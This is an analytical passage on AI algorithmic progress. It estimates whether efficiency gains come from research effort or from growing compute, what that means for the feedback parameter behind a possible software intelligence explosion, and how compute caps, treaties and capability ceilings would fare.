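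Researchers also publish less after they leave academia for industry. Akcigit and colleagues compared them with similar researchers who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 65 per cent fewer papers a year, relative to the comparison group, and obtaining more than six times as many patents. If a university team later publishes a method that a company already uses privately, the university will get the credit. Catalogues of published work could therefore greatly understate industry's contribution, and nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

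### How quickly others catch up

Secrecy rarely protects a breakthrough for long. In late 2020, DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but gave only an outline of how it worked. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute as training AlphaFold 2. The team still used 64 GPUs for four weeks, far more than the four GPUs reported in the survey of academics.

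Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024, and several other laboratories released their own within months. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. DeepSeek's version, R1, may have taken a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

Fast copying doesn't show that the copiers could have made the discovery themselves. They knew the problem had a solution and roughly what kind to look for, which avoids many failed experiments. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first one did. But reproductions do show that a method can work with much less compute than its inventors used.

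Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs or talk to friends at other companies. A laboratory can also learn from a rival's model by training on its answers. DeepSeek transferred much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with its Claude models, which could amount to 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that this kind of training can reduce the compute needed several-fold.

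Copying other laboratories' methods has not removed the need for experiments. MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the compute, partly because laboratories with more compute copy too.

Methods spread widely, so the efficiency of a laboratory's models is a poor guide to what it discovered. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses methods from Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and the universities of Edinburgh and Freiburg.

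## How the explanation changes the feedback parameter

Forecasts about automated research depend more on how much research a discovery took, and whether research caused the gain, than on who made the discovery. The feedback parameter r is the number of doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort. An estimate of r is too high if it counts gains that came from compute as gains from research.

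### Deriving r

Most estimates start from a simple version of the production function for research:

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ again accounts for duplicated work, and β measures how much harder it gets to find improvements as efficiency rises.

Suppose that efficiency grows at a steady rate. Then R^λ must be rising exactly as fast as A^β, or the growth rate would change. If g_A and g_R are the yearly growth rates of efficiency and research effort, in natural logarithms, this means

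λ · g_R = β · g_A, so r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

Analysts can therefore estimate r without knowing λ or β separately. If research effort doubles every year and efficiency doubles every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, efficiency doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of effort, so r is 1.5. Yearly and cumulative effort give the same result here, because the running total of a steadily growing quantity grows at the same rate as the quantity.

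### When AI systems do the research

Now suppose that AI systems have replaced the human researchers and that the amount of hardware is fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R = k·A for some constant k. Substituting this into the formula gives

growth rate of A = θ · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up as A rises if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

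Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and the first two papers double efficiency. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. In reality, r would have to fall below 1 as software approached its physical limits. The model has no duplicated work (λ is 1), so r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

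Progress can be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year.

How quickly progress accelerates depends on λ as well as r. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which gives an r of about 1.4. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they find that progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which is hard to believe when researchers duplicate each other's work. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden assume a λ of 0.6.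 With that value and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

The step R = k·A is also problematic because the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the compute each one needs while working, whereas most estimates of r use the compute needed for training. If each doubling of training efficiency multiplies research capacity by 2^m, the condition for acceleration becomes m·r > 1. According to Davidson and Houlden, making training four times as efficient makes running the model two to four times as efficient, which puts m between a half and 1. They also argue that better training produces AI researchers that are more capable as well as ones that need less compute to run, and that this raises m to about 2. The uncertainty about m is therefore as large as most of the corrections for compute.

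### Published estimates

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. The table includes the results of two earlier papers, as reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied computer chess, and Ho and Parker Whitfill studied several fields of AI.

| Source | Based on | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
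| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Image recognition, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability*, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Research effort in these ratios is as uncertain as efficiency. Ho and Whitfill measured it by counting the people who had published papers in each field. Chan and colleagues point out that a narrow definition of the field leaves out people elsewhere whose ideas helped, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. Either mistake biases r if the number of people wrongly left out or included grew at a different rate from the rest.

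### Subtracting gains from larger training runs

Some old innovations give larger efficiency gains at larger scale. As training runs grow, these innovations add ε · g_C to measured efficiency growth, where g_C is the growth rate of training compute and ε is the percentage rise in the gain for each 1 per cent rise in compute. This term is zero when hardware is fixed, so a forecaster should subtract it from measured growth before dividing by g_R.

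A doubling time of eight months is a gain of 2.83-fold a year, or 1.04 in natural logarithms. The lines that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small LSTMs and Transformers imply an ε of about 0.33. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, g_C is 1.41 and the term to subtract, εg_C, is about 0.46. That leaves 0.58 for new methods, or 55 per cent of the measured growth. This reduces an r of 1.5 to 0.83, so progress that was expected to accelerate would instead slow down.

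Two other calculations reduce r by a similar proportion. On a logarithmic scale, the 155-fold gain that Tillman reports for a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP is 51 per cent of the 21,400-fold gain with growing compute, which would reduce r from 1.5 to 0.76. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16, or 56 per cent, based on two studies of image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which tracked the compute needed for one fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months. The agreement is encouraging but partly accidental, because the two estimates for language models rest on the same small experiments and the two image-recognition studies covered different years.

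The correction has less effect if efficiency has been rising faster. Ho's best guess for all stages of training is tenfold a year, or 2.30 in natural logarithms. Subtracting the same 0.46 for scale leaves 1.84, 1.8 times the original 1.04, so an r of 1.5 would rise to about 2.7. Ho says that replacing the old rate of threefold a year with tenfold should raise estimates of r "several-fold", but because r depends on the logarithm of the rate, the change would only about double them. In this example, the corrected r is above 1 if the measured gain is more than about 3.2-fold a year, and many published rates are close to that.

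These calculations are only illustrative, because their inputs come from different sources. The ε of 0.33 describes how one change of architecture affected pretraining loss, whereas the tenfold rate includes better data and post-training, for which nobody has measured ε. There would also be almost nothing to subtract if the reference algorithm were an older Transformer instead of an LSTM. Dividing today's rate by the past decade's growth in research effort may also be wrong, because the periods differ and Ho is unsure what the rate was before the recent growth in post-training.

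Subtracting the growing benefit of old innovations could also correct some estimates twice. Several of the higher rates come partly from tracking one fixed level of capability, which already leaves out that benefit, so the whole subtraction could be a mistake for those rates.

*Efficiency vs Capability* mostly avoids using training efficiency. It prefers to measure the fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a given score on a test of graduate-level science. But growth in training compute can also contribute to that fall, because a developer can train a small model for longer or distil it from a larger one. If only a tenth of the measured efficiency growth depended on rising compute, the central estimate would fall below 1, from 1.07 to 0.96.

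### The level at which compute is fixed

Tillman's figure of 155 measures how much the inventions of 2017 to 2025 help someone who trains with 10¹⁸ FLOP. An automated laboratory's compute would also be fixed, but at the much higher level its existing chips provide. Tillman notes that the doubling time would differ at another level of compute.

The 21,400-fold gain is for the best methods of 2025 over an LSTM at about 10²³ FLOP. If a laboratory had had 10²³ FLOP available for each run in both 2017 and 2025, the same inventions would have given it the same gain. So fixed compute stops the inventions a laboratory already uses from becoming more valuable each year, but it doesn't by itself make scale-dependent inventions less valuable.

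Subtracting ε · g_C may overcorrect because it measures the value of each past invention at the compute budgets of the year it appeared, and a similar invention made today would be worth more from the start. Whether this helps an automated laboratory depends on how many such inventions remain, which cannot be inferred from past growth rates.

### Holding experiment compute fixed

Researchers also need compute for experiments, and a fixed stock of chips limits this as well. If labour and experiment compute have an elasticity of substitution of 1, research effort is

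R = L^a · K^(1−a)

where L is labour, K is experiment compute and a is the weight on labour. With K fixed and AI systems supplying the labour, doubling A multiplies R by only 2^a. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(aλ−β), so progress accelerates only if a·r > 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives the same condition in different notation. If labour and compute have equal weight, as Davidson and Houlden assume, r has to be above 2.

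Past research effort needs the same treatment, since laboratories gained experiment compute as well as staff:

r = g_A / (a·g_L + (1−a)·g_K)

The table assumes that research labour doubles every year, that experiment and training compute each grow 4.1-fold a year, and that *a* is one half. A value above 1 means that progress accelerates.

| Measured yearly gain | Labour only (r) | Labour only, minus gains from scale (r) | Fixed experiment compute (a·r) | Fixed experiment compute, minus gains from scale (a·r) |
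|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83-fold | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.87 |

In this example, the correction for experiment compute is larger than the one for scale. With both corrections, even a tenfold yearly gain doesn't quite produce an explosion. But all the inputs are assumptions, and small changes to them would raise the feedback parameter from 0.87 to above 1.

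Davidson has argued that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. Accounting for this means replacing K with K·A in the formula, but the laboratory stays on the same side of the threshold, because the condition and the estimate of r both change and the two changes cancel exactly. With A in both parts of R, an automated laboratory's research effort would again double whenever efficiency doubled, so the condition would go back to r > 1, as if there were no bottleneck. However, the compute needed per experiment was falling in the past too, so past research effort must have grown faster than the table assumes, which lowers the estimate of r.

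The result is different if only near-frontier experiments are useful. The number of these that laboratories can run has hardly grown, because frontier runs have grown along with the compute available. If g_K is zero in the formula, a·r equals g_A/g_L, and the labour-only columns of the table are correct. This still assumes an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is close to zero, as Whitfill and Wu estimated for near-frontier experiments, fixed compute limits research effort, and even an r of 3 would not overcome that limit.

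### Davidson and Houlden's adjustments

Davidson and Houlden had already applied both corrections for compute and several others. They started from Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency in image recognition doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers.

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous | 2.8 |
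| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for methods suited to ever larger runs | 1.7 |
| Researchers will have used up some of the easier improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

Their r already includes the weight on labour, so the threshold for acceleration is still 1. They treat 0.4 to 3.6 as the plausible range for r and put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60 per cent. Their simulations also allow for a large initial speed-up when AI systems take over the research. They conclude that software progress alone would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but that it is unlikely (about 20 per cent) to compress more than ten years into less than one.

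The result depends heavily on the doubling for more capable researchers. The factor of 2 is based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. Without the doubling, and with the other adjustments in the same proportions, the final estimate would be about 0.6.

As a check, they calculated r from the cost of running models, ignoring improvements in capability, and got a value between 1 and 2. They considered it fairly likely that r is above 1 on this measure too. But that calculation leaves out the reductions for fixed experiment compute and fixed training runs. Applying those in the same proportions would lower r to between 0.4 and 0.8.

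Davidson and Houlden reduce r only modestly, from 4 to 3, to account for experiment compute. If experiment compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, giving the two equal weight would have halved r. They chose a smaller cut partly because the number of near-frontier experiments had not grown. That is consistent with the algebra, provided labour can still replace experiments reasonably well.

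### Gains from better data

The effect of better data on r depends on what produced the data. If researchers improved it by writing better filters or removing duplicates, the gain belongs in A, their work belongs in R, and no correction is necessary. AI systems that can do the same work would keep the feedback loop going. The efficiency gain from a filter may shrink in larger runs, which would make ε negative. In that case, growing budgets would have hidden some of the researchers' progress, and correcting for this would raise r.

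If laboratories got more synthetic data by running larger teacher models for longer, part of the gain from that data came from growing compute. A forecaster should subtract that part, as with the growing benefit of the Transformer. A laboratory with fixed hardware could still find better ways to generate text, but it could generate more text only by making its models use less compute or by taking chips from other work.

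Text and demonstrations from paid experts are a third input to progress, alongside research labour and experiment compute. Suppose half of a measured gain came from hiring more experts each year. If the number of experts stopped growing and AI systems couldn't replace them, an r of 1.5 would fall to 0.75. If AI systems could write equally good examples, r would stay at 1.5.

Ho thinks training compute may be less of a bottleneck for progress that comes from better data, and raises the possibility that better reinforcement learning environments alone could drive a software intelligence explosion. Ho doesn't know how far this could go, and adds that improving data could itself depend on scale.

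Chan and colleagues expect the answer to vary between fields. They say the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks let models learn from their own attempts. AI research is similar because an AI system can change a training method, measure the result and keep what works. Biology may need slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. An explosion driven by better data might therefore make AI systems much better at AI research before it made them much better at medicine. That could still be enough to sustain the explosion, because the loop depends only on their ability to do AI research.

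### Eth and Davidson, Ho and Tillman

In March 2025, eight months before Gundlach and colleagues published their experiments, Eth and Davidson suggested that researchers might have been finding the easiest improvements at each new scale of hardware. They began with estimates of r for several kinds of software, from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After adjusting upward for post-training and new capabilities, they put r at 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to roughly 0.5 to 2 because hardware would stop growing, and concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely".

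Judging by the later experiments, halving r is about right for the scale effect alone. But Eth and Davidson's cut also has to account for the loss of growth in experiment compute, so it may be too small. They give several reasons to expect that AI researchers could need less compute, for example by designing better experiments, stopping them as soon as the result is clear and working more on techniques that need little training. It seems plausible that these savings could help for a while, but nobody has shown that they could replace growth in compute through many doublings.

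Ho raises r to account for faster measured progress and lowers it to account for the contribution of larger training runs. Ho finds the evidence for the second correction suggestive but shaky, and now thinks an explosion is less likely than before, though still possible. Ho gives about a 15 per cent chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

Ho also writes that, to his knowledge, no existing model explicitly treats growth in training compute as a source of software progress. The equations do omit it, but Davidson and Houlden had reduced their estimate for that reason. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether AI researchers could find enough new methods at a fixed scale. Ho mentions two ways to do this: a few inventions that work extremely well at the available scale, or a very large number of small ones. He suspects that both are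 hard, since otherwise people would have found them already. Their failure to do so is reasonable evidence about what today's researchers can find, but weaker evidence about what millions of AI researchers could find.

Tillman thinks scale dependence could make an explosion either less or more likely. It could be less likely because progress at fixed compute was slower than it appeared and will probably stay slower, which is the argument behind the 155-fold figure. But the past may be a poor guide, in which case an explosion could be more likely. Tillman pictures inventions as lying in separate pools, each opening only when training runs reach a certain size. If compute grew from 10²⁷ to 10³² FLOP before an explosion began, AI researchers might find many methods that don't work at today's scale.

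In support, Tillman points out that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet humans can do many things that other primates can't, and that organising 10,000 people well probably brings greater gains than organising ten. These analogies make larger pools conceivable, but they don't show how many useful algorithms the pools contain or how hard they are to find. An explosion on fixed hardware would also be limited to the pools already open. It could begin quickly if human researchers had barely explored the newest pool, then slow as the AI systems exhausted it, because opening another would take larger training runs.

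## What each explanation predicts if compute is limited

To stop training runs from getting larger, governments could cap the size of a single run, limit the compute that laboratories use for experiments, or restrict research itself. The effect on later efficiency gains depends on whether those gains come from researcher effort or from compute scale.

| What governments limit | If researcher effort drives gains | If scale drives gains | If data drives gains |
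|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Gains continue as long as research does | Old inventions stop becoming more valuable, so gains slow | Filtering still helps, but nobody can train larger teacher models |
| Experiment compute | Gains slow unless researchers can manage with fewer experiments | Old inventions keep becoming more valuable if final runs grow, but new ones may be harder to find | Tests of new datasets slow down, but the work of paid experts doesn't |
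| Research | Gains stop once developers have adopted the existing methods | Gains continue as long as runs grow | Gains continue if developers can still collect and buy data |

### A cap on training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues consider such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but necessary here.

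One argument is that any fixed cap on compute becomes less effective over time, because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Sixteen H100s running at a third of their theoretical speed would take about six years to train a model that requires 10²⁴ operations. After four years of threefold annual gains, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 27 days.

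Tillman, writing for Forethought, replies that this trend comes from a period when training runs were growing. If most of the gains depended on that growth, efficiency would improve more slowly under a cap, the cap would work longer, and there would be less need to ban research. For example, removing the estimated contribution of larger runs reduces a yearly gain of 2.83-fold to about 1.8-fold. After four years at that rate, the 16 chips would still need about seven months.

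It isn't clear that the slower rate is the right one. The effect of a compute cap depends on how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, and some estimates measure that directly. Ho and colleagues matched three earlier models with later ones of equal capability and found yearly gains of 1.7- to 4.1-fold. Those comparisons already exclude the growing value of old inventions, although they use few models. Two analyses of progress since GPT-2 give only 1.6- to 1.7-fold, which is closer to the rate Tillman's argument depends on.

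Scher and colleagues also give two reasons for restricting research that don't depend on the yearly trend. A different approach to AI might need far less compute, and a single invention might suddenly produce years' worth of progress, as they think the Transformer did. The second danger is greater if the scale explanation is right. Gundlach and colleagues fitted lines to small runs, and extending those lines to the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP gives the Transformer a gain of about 5,800-fold over the LSTM. If progress comes mainly from a few inventions like that, a cap may work well for years and then fail with little warning.

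Better data could also weaken a cap. The treaty would let people keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and these models could generate training text for smaller ones. Inspectors could forbid the use of such text in monitored runs, but runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

### A limit on experiment compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model what happens if experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic research. In the long run,

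growth rate of A = (λ/β) · g_E

where g_E is the growth rate of experiment compute, and A, λ and β have the same meanings as in the formula for r. If experiment compute grows half as fast, so eventually does efficiency. If it stops growing, the growth of efficiency gradually falls towards zero.

OpenAI projects that compute growth will slow after about 2028. In one forecast based on that projection, AI that succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a person a month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay reflects slower growth in both training and experiment compute.

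Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out labour is contestable, and an appendix adds it:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) · [(1 − a) · g_E + a · g_L]

Here g_L is the growth rate of research labour and a is labour's weight. Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight, the workforce doubles every year and experiment compute had been growing 4.1-fold a year. Freezing experiment compute would then remove two thirds of the growth, cutting the yearly gain from 2.83-fold to about 1.4-fold. The loss would be greater if researchers and experiments were closer to perfect complements.

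AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (2026), a list of open research questions, estimates that a tenfold cut in research and development compute would make an intelligence explosion 6 times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the relationship is a power law, halving the compute would make the explosion about 1.7 times slower.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has suggested requiring companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20 per cent for research and development, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox. A company that now uses 60 per cent for research and development would have to cut that compute to a third. Under the same power law, its research would run at slightly less than half its current speed. But the rule limits the share of compute used for research, not the amount, so the company would have as much research compute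 as before once its total compute had tripled.

If final training runs kept growing while experiments were frozen, measured efficiency would keep rising for a while because old inventions help more in larger runs. A regulator who saw this might wrongly conclude that the limit on research wasn't working.

### Why Barnett and Gundlach seem to disagree

Barnett concludes from the catalogue of 36 innovations that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Gundlach and colleagues write that limits on compute "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress." Most of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Barnett counts how many of the innovations researchers could still have found with limited compute, giving each equal weight regardless of how much compute it saves. Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much compute the innovations save in large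 runs.

The Transformer shows how both explanations can be right. Under one cap Barnett considers, a research budget of 10²¹ FLOP a month, the experiments in the original Transformer paper would have used 4 per cent of one month's budget, so the cap would not have prevented the discovery. But the discovery's value depends on how large a training run is then allowed. Although the number of innovations is the same in each case, by the fitted lines the Transformer's gain is about 62-fold if the limit is 10¹⁸ FLOP, 760-fold at GPT-2's training compute and 5,800-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP.

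Chinchilla's rule is different because the monthly budget would have made it hard to discover. Repeating all the published experiments would have taken almost nine years, although a team with so little compute would surely have run fewer. Missing the rule would have been a modest loss for developers also limited to GPT-2's compute, because its gain at that scale is only about 2.2-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on scaling also make inventions harder to find, because small tests can hide their value. Barnett disagrees, and the historical evidence favours Barnett's view, since the invention with by far the largest estimated gain was developed on only eight chips. But future inventions may need more compute. Barnett projects that, if past trends continue, the median innovation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP to develop by 2028, excluding those that need almost no compute. A cap that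 would have had little effect on the inventions of 2017 could then rule out many new ones.

The proposed treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run would not have prevented any of the 36 innovations in the catalogue, since the one that used the most compute took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP in total. Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty proposal, says that compute caps probably need to be combined with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

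### Letting compute grow while holding algorithms back

Some plans would restrict algorithms instead of compute. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries would set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. Growing compute would provide most of the improvement. Companies could still study new algorithms, but they would have to publish them, and a consortium of governments would decide which were too dangerous to use.

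Second, Tillman argues that this becomes harder if algorithms depend on scale. According to Forethought, the largest training runs in the plan grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² in 2035. An invention whose value rises with scale as steeply as the Transformer's would save about 90 times as much compute at the end of that period as at the start. Researchers would find it hard to overlook, and larger runs might also make new sets of algorithms available.

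This is a good reason to doubt that governments could stop people from *finding* better algorithms, but the plan mainly restricts using them. Inspectors in monitored data centres might be able to enforce a ban on a method everyone knows about. But the temptation to break the ban would grow with the method's value, so Tillman's argument still has some force. The ceiling on capability also covers gains from better data, which a list of banned algorithms would miss.

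Scale dependence would also help the plan by putting secret projects at a disadvantage. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent for secret projects. If a secret project's runs were 1.5 per cent as large as the legal ones, an invention like the Transformer would give it only about a quarter of the efficiency gain. The AI Futures Project therefore asks how governments could encourage algorithms that work well only at large scale. But a quarter of a thousandfold gain is still 250-fold, so this would not make secret projects harmless.

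In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), Davidson objects that the growing stock of chips would be dangerous if the agreement collapsed. Under the plan, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion 5 times faster, it would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. Anyone who broke the agreement could also immediately use all the published but forbidden algorithms.

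Davidson leans towards freezing hardware first and raising capability slowly through better software. The scale explanation predicts that software would then improve more slowly than in the past, which may suit a plan meant to slow AI down. But algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Davidson suggests favouring algorithms that need a lot of compute, so that small projects can't use them. The freeze would make this harder, because developers could no longer expect larger runs to make such algorithms more valuable.

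### Large and small developers

Even without any legal limit, most developers have much less compute than the largest companies. If an invention's gain grows with scale, publishing it helps the largest companies more than other developers.

Suppose two developers train LSTMs, one with 10¹⁸ FLOP and the other with 10²² FLOP. Both read the same paper and switch to Transformers without buying more chips. The lines that Gundlach and colleagues fitted give the following results.

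| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10¹⁸ | 10²² |
| Compute-equivalent gain | 62 | 1,300 |
| Effective compute, measured against the LSTM (FLOP) | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Loss before the switch | 4.37 | 3.23 |
| Loss after the switch | 3.77 | 2.73 |

The large developer started with 10,000 times as much effective compute as the small one and now has about 200,000 times as much. The small developer would always have needed a lot of compute to match the large one with an LSTM, but because of the paper it now needs about 20 times as much as before.

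However, the gap in loss between the two developers' models narrows slightly, because the small developer's loss falls by 0.60 and the large developer's by 0.51. Which measure matters more depends on how a given drop in loss affects a model's abilities.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade for someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP. Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, would give a larger, 32-fold improvement in hardware over the same period. For developers at the frontier, they extrapolate an algorithmic gain in the thousands.

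Better data can have the opposite effect. Filtering helped small models most in Mohri and colleagues' experiments, so a published filter may help a university group more than a frontier laboratory. Distillation also favours developers who are behind, since someone else has paid to build the stronger model.
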